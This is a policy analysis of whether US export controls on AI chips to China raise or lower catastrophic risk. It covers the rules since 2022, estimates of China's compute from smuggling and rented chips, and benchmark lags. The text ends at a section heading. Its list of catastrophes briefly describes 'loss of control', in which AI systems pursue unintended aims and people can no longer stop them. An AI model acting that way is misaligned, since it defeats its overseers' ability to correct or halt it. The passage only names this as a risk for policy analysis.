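# Whether AI chip export controls on China raise or lower global catastrophic risk

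## The export controls and the risks at stake

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built to train or run large AI models. To sell a listed chip to a Chinese buyer, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules. In a release on the 2022 and 2023 rules, the bureau said they aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

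The controls could meet the Commerce Department's goals and still raise the risk of a global catastrophe, meaning harm on a worldwide scale up to and including human extinction. People who work on reducing that risk disagree about how the controls affect it. With fewer chips, Chinese developers may reach dangerous capabilities later, which would leave more time to prepare for them. But the controls may also damage relations with the Chinese government, whose cooperation any worldwide limit on AI would need, and may push both the United States and China to build AI faster.

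### Chips and the firms that can withhold them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running enormous amounts of data through the model. This training is mostly multiplication and addition that can be split among many processors working at once, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw images. The Khaleej Times, in *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, reports that OpenAI trains and improves ChatGPT on tens of thousands of GPUs. The number a developer needs depends on the quality of the chip, the size of the model, the amount of data and the time available, so a developer with worse chips can sometimes compensate by using more of them or training for longer. Developers also need chips to run the finished model for its users. The computing power used for training and running models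 is usually called "compute".

Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It also depends on other specialised machines from American and Japanese companies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A newcomer would need years to replace any of these suppliers.

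Under the "foreign direct product rule", certain goods made abroad need a US licence if American technology or software was used to make them. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China can still fall under the controls. The US also relies on the restrictions that its allies the Netherlands and Japan place on their own makers of chipmaking equipment.

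The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rate is doubled because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same score. The H200 also scores 15,832, although it has more and faster memory. TPP doesn't count memory, which matters a good deal when a company runs a large model for many users.

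### The rules since 2022

The United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. China's government had already set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading semiconductor industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030, so some of its later investment in chipmaking would have happened without any American embargo.

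The present controls date from 7 October 2022. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule (a rule that takes effect before the public has commented) that day on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The United States had already barred sales of such chips to the Chinese military. The new rule also applied to civilian buyers, because American officials doubted that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. It also covered components for building chipmaking machines and stopped American citizens from helping to maintain advanced chip factories in China.

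Nvidia responded by designing versions of its chips for China with slower connections between them, since connection speed was one of the rule's tests. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced that test with one for performance density, roughly the computing performance per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) lists the other changes: licence requirements for 43 countries, to stop resale through third parties; controls on more kinds of chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions; and 13 more names on the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

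On 2 December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory to its controls. A competitive AI chip needs this memory as well as a fast processor. The rule also covered more chipmaking equipment and software, and it extended American jurisdiction over more goods made abroad, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and covered the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips without a national cap. Most other countries were capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, though approved cloud companies could exceed that. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would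 not enforce the rule but left the older controls on China in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

The United States then loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to China in exchange for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Bureau's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial, under which the Bureau refuses nearly every application, with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The legal news service JD Supra (2026) reports that a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 to qualify for this review. The MI325X is just below that limit at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at 36,000.

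Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes several conditions that sellers must meet, including enough supply left over for American customers, security procedures at the buyer, disclosure of certain remote users, and independent testing in the United States before export. Because of the testing, chips made in Taiwan pass through American customs on their way to China, so the US government can collect its share through a 25 per cent import tariff proclaimed on 14 January. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from anywhere other than the United States still face a presumption of denial.

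Permission to sell led to few sales at first, partly because Beijing also has to approve imports. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James reports that American licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

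By then Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were renting time on them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with an interim final rule, which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order has changed the official term. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced models could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

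The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. A subsidiary counts as based where its ultimate parent is. The Bureau adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier has this knowledge. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

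The 12 million TPP threshold represents a fairly small amount of hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold, a number press reports round to 750. It takes only 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence.

A developer just below the threshold could have 757 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, these chips would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 50,000 would complete 66 times as many in the same period. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of frontier training (training models at or near the highest general capability reached at the time), and it covers many companies that only adapt existing models or run them for customers. Because the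 Bureau will consider applications one by one, how much computing power the rule takes away depends on how many licences the Bureau grants.

Two other provisions target workarounds. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of onward shipment to forbidden buyers, now requires a licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the sale. Foreign factories also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls. A gap seems to remain for compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, which the text does not cover, according to the National Law Review, because no chips are exported.

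It is unclear whether the Bureau has authority for everything in the rule. It had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let it regulate such services. Congress had not passed the bill, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau maintains that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, but another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. In *No Red Flags* (4 December 2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman expected more legislation, including the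 remote-access bill.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

The word "risk" covers several dangers here, and a policy can reduce one while raising another.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a huge scale, for instance to help make a pathogen or attack power and water systems. The Bureau's reasons for the November rule come closest to this danger. The risk depends heavily on how many people have access to a capable model, and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

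*Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue aims people did not intend, and people can no longer stop them. This can happen even if the developer intends no harm. Such a system could come from an American or a Chinese laboratory, so an American lead reduces the risk only if it makes developers more careful.

*Great-power war* mainly means war between the United States and China, which could involve nuclear weapons. Either government could be driven to war if it feared that AI was about to give the other a decisive advantage. Chip factories are also concentrated in Taiwan, which China claims, and this gives the two countries another reason to be wary of each other.

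*Lasting concentration of power* means that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody can later take back. A policy that secures an overwhelming lead for the United States is also relevant to this risk, though people who raise it often have Beijing in mind.

### Three policies to compare

"Do the controls lower the risk?" has no answer until one says what would replace them. Three policies cover most of the debate.

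Under tight controls, Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy AI chips near the frontier or rent large amounts of compute abroad, and the United States puts serious effort into enforcement. Under partial sales, they can buy older or weaker chips on certain conditions, but not the newest ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the H200 decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) release, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Under free sale, civilian buyers in China could buy any AI chip without a licence, as they could before October 2022.

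At the end of 2026, the United States permits some H200 sales to China, but since November it has moved towards tight control of rented compute. A government could also sell chips freely while withholding lithography machines, which would leave Chinese developers well supplied but dependent on foreign chips. Selling chips freely now would not restore the situation of 2022, because Chinese chipmakers have had four years of protection from their strongest competitor. An argument for repealing the controls may therefore fail as an argument for never having imposed them, and vice versa.

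The table lists the main ways the controls could affect catastrophic risk and whether people usually claim each one raises or lowers it. The first two work only if the controls keep compute from China (smuggling and rented chips reduce this effect) and the shortage delays Chinese models.

| Path | How it would work | Catastrophe mainly affected | Claimed effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower spread | Dangerous capabilities reach fewer people, later | Misuse | Lower |
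| Longer American lead | US developers have time to spend on safety, if they choose to | Loss of control | Lower or none |
| Racing | Both countries build faster or with less care | Loss of control | Higher |
| Trust and bargaining | Agreements become harder, or Washington gains something to trade for one | Loss of control, war | Either |
| Indigenous production | China makes chips that foreign suppliers cannot withhold or count | Loss of control, misuse | Higher |
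| Unequal power | One country gains an advantage that others cannot undo | Concentration of power | Either |
| Preventive attack | A government that is falling behind strikes before the gap grows | War | Higher |
| Taiwan | China's stake in intact Taiwanese chip factories changes | War | Either |

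## How much computing power the controls keep from China

Chinese companies get computing power from four sources: chips designed in China, foreign chips imported legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in data centres abroad. The controls leave all four at least partly open. Adding up the sources shows how much computing power China has despite the controls, and removing them one at a time shows which gap matters most.

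Because these chips differ, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so a large total can overstate what a company could do with a mix of weaker chips.

### The total and the American advantage

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the four sources in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) and put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer, working separately, also arrived at 2.8 million in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which estimated how much compute China's chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and training runs need. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because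 the demand-side total depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The analysis put the minimum need at 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. Its range for that share was 10 to 30 per cent, which would give totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

The most recent estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. In October it put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Some of the increase since April must be growth, but 4.6 million was already within ChinaTalk's range. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 by the research firm IDC and the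 server maker Inspur. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 2.6 million H100s, and the count probably excludes chips rented abroad.

Estimates of the American advantage vary even more, because they measure different things. Epoch AI data used in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* show that the main US cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. That is nearly six times ChinaTalk's April total for China, although some of those chips serve foreign customers, including Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to AI computing power in general. That is hard to believe, because 16 times 4.6 million is 74 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Epoch AI's worldwide count.

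The gap in this year's production is even wider. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. That is a ratio of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1, but many of the American chips go to buyers in other countries. Of these measures, the 16 to 1 ratio is the most relevant to who can train frontier models.

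### Domestic chips and licensed imports

Domestic chips are probably the largest of the four sources and the hardest to convert into H100s. Chinese companies will have up to 3.5 million domestic chips this year, about 1 million of them made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Huawei accounts for 1.6 million of these chips. James describes a leaked transcript of a DeepSeek investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, that puts Huawei's total at only about 750,000. Some of the difference may come from counting dies (individual pieces of silicon) rather than processors, since some Huawei processors contain two dies.

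Huawei's contribution is much smaller when measured by performance. One B300 does 8-bit work about as fast as 2.3 H100s, so the range Feith cites is equivalent to 140,000 to 360,000 H100s for 2026. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Licensed imports have added far less computing power than the licences allow. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and AMD equivalents to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. In May about ten companies had permission to buy but none had received a chip, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few.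 ByteDance and Tencent then took about 10,000 each, and by November several large internet companies had received about that many. Tens of thousands of chips have therefore reached the mainland, probably less than a tenth of those approved.

The main obstacle is now Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so letting them in would raise China's total by about 13 per cent. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason.

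The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in several smuggling cases, that would be 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

Before the H200, the main legal import was the H20, one of the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. Between 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for the H20, China bought enough of them to match the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, which are legal to export but mostly suit simpler work.

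### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the sum by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of resellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gives about 700,000.

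The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply far more smuggling than one of 80 per cent. Earlier estimates offer only limited support. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used parts of the same model for its reseller calculation, so any mistake in those parts would affect all three figures. Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

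Smuggling has not come close to meeting demand. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere recently cost $2.8 million in China. If smugglers could bring in as many as buyers wanted, competition among them would push the price down towards the world level. The gap suggests that the controls keep many of the best chips out of China.

Two cases make up most of the reported total. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that several employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, though they explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China in the indictment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's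 sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, well over a third of all the chips in the reported cases.

Nobody has proved that those chips went to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia, and Malaysia is examining whether chips then left the country. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing. Chinese financing records list the $270 million in servers under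 firms linked to Huang, who controlled Megaspeed until 2025, but they do not establish that the servers contained banned chips.

### Rented compute

Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad until November 2026 because the hardware never entered China. An operator in Malaysia, for instance, could import the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance both trained models this way, according to Financial Times reporting that Jacobs describes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.

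Most of this capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI tracks foreign data centres with links to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the tracked computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Tracked capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026.

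The Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Nikkei, as cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These shares are consistent with the institute's own totals, which put rented compute at 1.0 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (32 per cent). ChinaTalk's November model gives about a fifth, although its April estimate was more than a third.

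A quarter is therefore a reasonable central figure, but a very uncertain one, because cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If China has 3.6 million inside its borders, the rented share of its total could be anywhere from 16 to 71 per cent.

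Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in large clusters and include newer models. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute Chinese developers could use for the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The United States can also monitor Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and later cut it off, more easily than with any other source. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists this among the arguments for leaving cloud access open.

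The November rule now threatens that supply. An operator that keeps its Chinese customers without obtaining a licence risks losing future deliveries, but the chips it already has would keep working. The rule may therefore do more to stop growth in rented compute than to reduce the existing amount. If rented compute stayed at 1.0 million through 2027 and nothing replaced the lost growth, China's forecast total for that year would fall from 8.8 to 7.0 million, or by 20 per cent. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, the total would fall by 32 per cent.

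ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented compute. The delay in China's AI models is probably shorter than the delay in its compute.

The rule's effect depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Much of ByteDance's business is recommending videos, so a broad reading of the rule's exemption for recommendation systems could exempt much of the rented computing power. Some customers may also move to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not clearly cover, or turn to smugglers.

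Other restrictions were already tightening. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their new business must come from non-Chinese customers. The Bureau returned without a decision applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented supply.

### Removing the leaks one at a time

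The calculation below starts from the October total of 4.6 million and subtracts each source of foreign chips. It combines figures from different researchers, so errors in any of those figures affect the remainder.

| Source removed | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range and basis | China's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | October 2026 estimate, no range given | 4.6 million |
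| Rented chips | 1.0 million | 670,000 to 9 million | 3.6 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million; Epoch AI, through 2025 | 2.9 million |
| Licensed H20s and H200s | 270,000 | 220,000 in H20s, plus an assumed 50,000 H200s | 2.7 million |

On these figures, rented compute is the largest leak. Removing it would cut China's total by 22 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for smuggled chips and 6 per cent for licensed ones. Removing all three would leave China with 58 per cent of its total and multiply the ratio of American to Chinese compute by 1.7, whatever the American total is.

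Smuggling may supply China with more computing power than renting does. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is higher than the amount Chinese companies are thought to rent, and the estimate leaves out chips smuggled in 2026. Rented compute still looks more important for the next two years, since the Institute for Progress expected it to nearly triple by the end of 2027.

The remaining 2.7 million is an upper estimate of domestic supply, because it also includes gaming cards and the Nvidia chips China legally bought under earlier rules. It may well be too high, since Epoch AI's figures imply that domestic production and legal imports together came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. China would have needed far more than Huawei's output to reach 2.7 million in less than a year. Other Chinese designers and unrecorded smuggling could explain part of the difference,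 or the 4.6 million could be an overestimate.

### What American spending explains

American companies would have more computing power than Chinese companies even if everyone could buy the same chips, because they spend more. Goldman Sachs expected the largest US cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to invest about $102 billion (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). China Telecom's research institute forecasts that the largest Chinese companies will spend about $89 billion on AI, Inc. Russia reports.

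Goldman's figures put US spending at 7.5 times China's, so the United States would have 7.5 times as much computing power if computing power followed spending. Its estimated advantage in training compute is 16 to 1, so the controls would account for a further factor of about 2. Stricter controls could widen the gap. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, or about three to six and a half times the ratio expected from spending alone.

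This calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips. The 3.4 million chips they sought in six months would cost about $85 billion at $25,000 each, most of a year's investment by the four largest companies. Some buyers may have applied for more chips than they needed because they expected their requests to be cut. But if unrestricted sales led Chinese companies to double their investment, the spending ratio would fall to 3.7 to 1, and the controls would account for a factor of more than 4.

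Chinese spending has limited room to rise. Chan told a House committee that the constraints on China's AI industry include capital as well as compute, and 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing's restrictions would also keep out some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. On present evidence, the controls multiply the American advantage in computing power by two to four, and most of the gap would probably exist without them.

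## How far less computing power delays Chinese frontier models

If the controls multiply the American advantage in computing power by two to four, their effect on Chinese models depends on what developers use computing power for and how fast they are improving anyway.

### Where developers use their compute

Developers use compute to train models, to run experiments on how to build the next one, and to serve users. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer then improves the model's reasoning and behaviour, often by rewarding it for solving problems. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55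 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 to 7 per cent.

The training run that a developer announces may use only a small share of its chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper on V3, a model from December 2024, that it trained the model for about two months on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of that generation, so the run used roughly 4 per cent of them. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, writes in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies use their other chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that need more than one attempt.

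A chip shortage probably hurts experiments first, because they can wait, while a company can reserve chips for its most important training run and serving users brings in money. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that compute shortages leave researchers in Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which also makes it harder for those companies to recruit people from American ones. A shortage of chips for serving users is easier to relieve, because other companies can run a developer's open-weight models on their own chips.

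### From a shortage to a delay

A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the operations has, in effect, doubled its computing power. "Effective compute" is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it grows when either does.

Suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor G every year in both countries, and that American developers have R times as much as Chinese ones. Chinese developers reach today's American level once their own effective compute has grown R times. After t years it has grown by G to the power t, so the delay is the t at which that equals R:

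delay in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

With R = 4 and G = 12, the delay is 1.39 / 2.48 = 0.56 years, or about 7 months. With slower growth, G = 5, it is about 10 months. These two values of G span a plausible range, and both assume that hardware triples every year. G is 12 if algorithms also become 4 times as efficient each year, which was Amodei's guess in 2025, and about 5 if they become 1.68 times as efficient, which was his team's older estimate.

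| American advantage (R) | Delay if G = 12 | Delay if G = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 21 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, so each doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months. For example, cutting a rival's supply from half of one's own to a quarter adds the same delay as cutting it from equal to half.

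The formula assumes that both countries improve at the same rate, which may be wrong. The Institute for Progress expects China's computing power to grow 1.9-fold in 2027, not threefold. If algorithms still improved fourfold, China's G would be 7.6, and a fourfold disadvantage would take 8 months to make up instead of 7. A shortage of experiments could also slow algorithmic progress, and the delay would then grow each year.

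G also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Faster growth shortens the delay in months, but more progress happens in each month.

A national ratio can also be misleading, because individual companies train the models. Several American companies divide the country's chips among themselves and their customers, while one Chinese company could concentrate its chips on a single large training run. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had at the time. Finally, the formula leaves out anything Chinese developers learn from American models, which would shorten the delay.

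### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The test used nine sets of tasks in five fields, including cyber-attacks and mathematics. CAISI (2026) scored the models with a statistical method from school examinations, which assumes that a model's odds of solving a task depend only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about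 12 times V4 Pro's.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 96 per cent. On an unpublished test that CAISI built, in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests before it had the results. Developers can also tune a model to published tests more easily than to unpublished ones.

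The argument resumed in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

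*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, notes that 24 of those 35 tests covered vision or "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None covered long documents or cyber-attacks. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to agentic work and short coding problems. The analyst then calculated a preliminary Epoch score for K3 from the available tests, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months when comparing trend lines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well behind on offensive cyber tasks.

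These figures measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. The lag is longer if it is counted as the time Chinese models will need to match the newest American ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it about 11 months later.

Other studies measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which is a rough guide to China's position because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's trend data, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months using data on the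 length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source and measure | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, own set of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| scaling01, estimated Epoch score | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
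| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Open-weight, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | Open-weight, September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The smallest gap reported in the news is in test scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent on LiveBench, another collection of tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. Because scores cannot exceed 100, strong models have similar scores near the top, and a few points may represent months of work.

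### Whether the lag has grown

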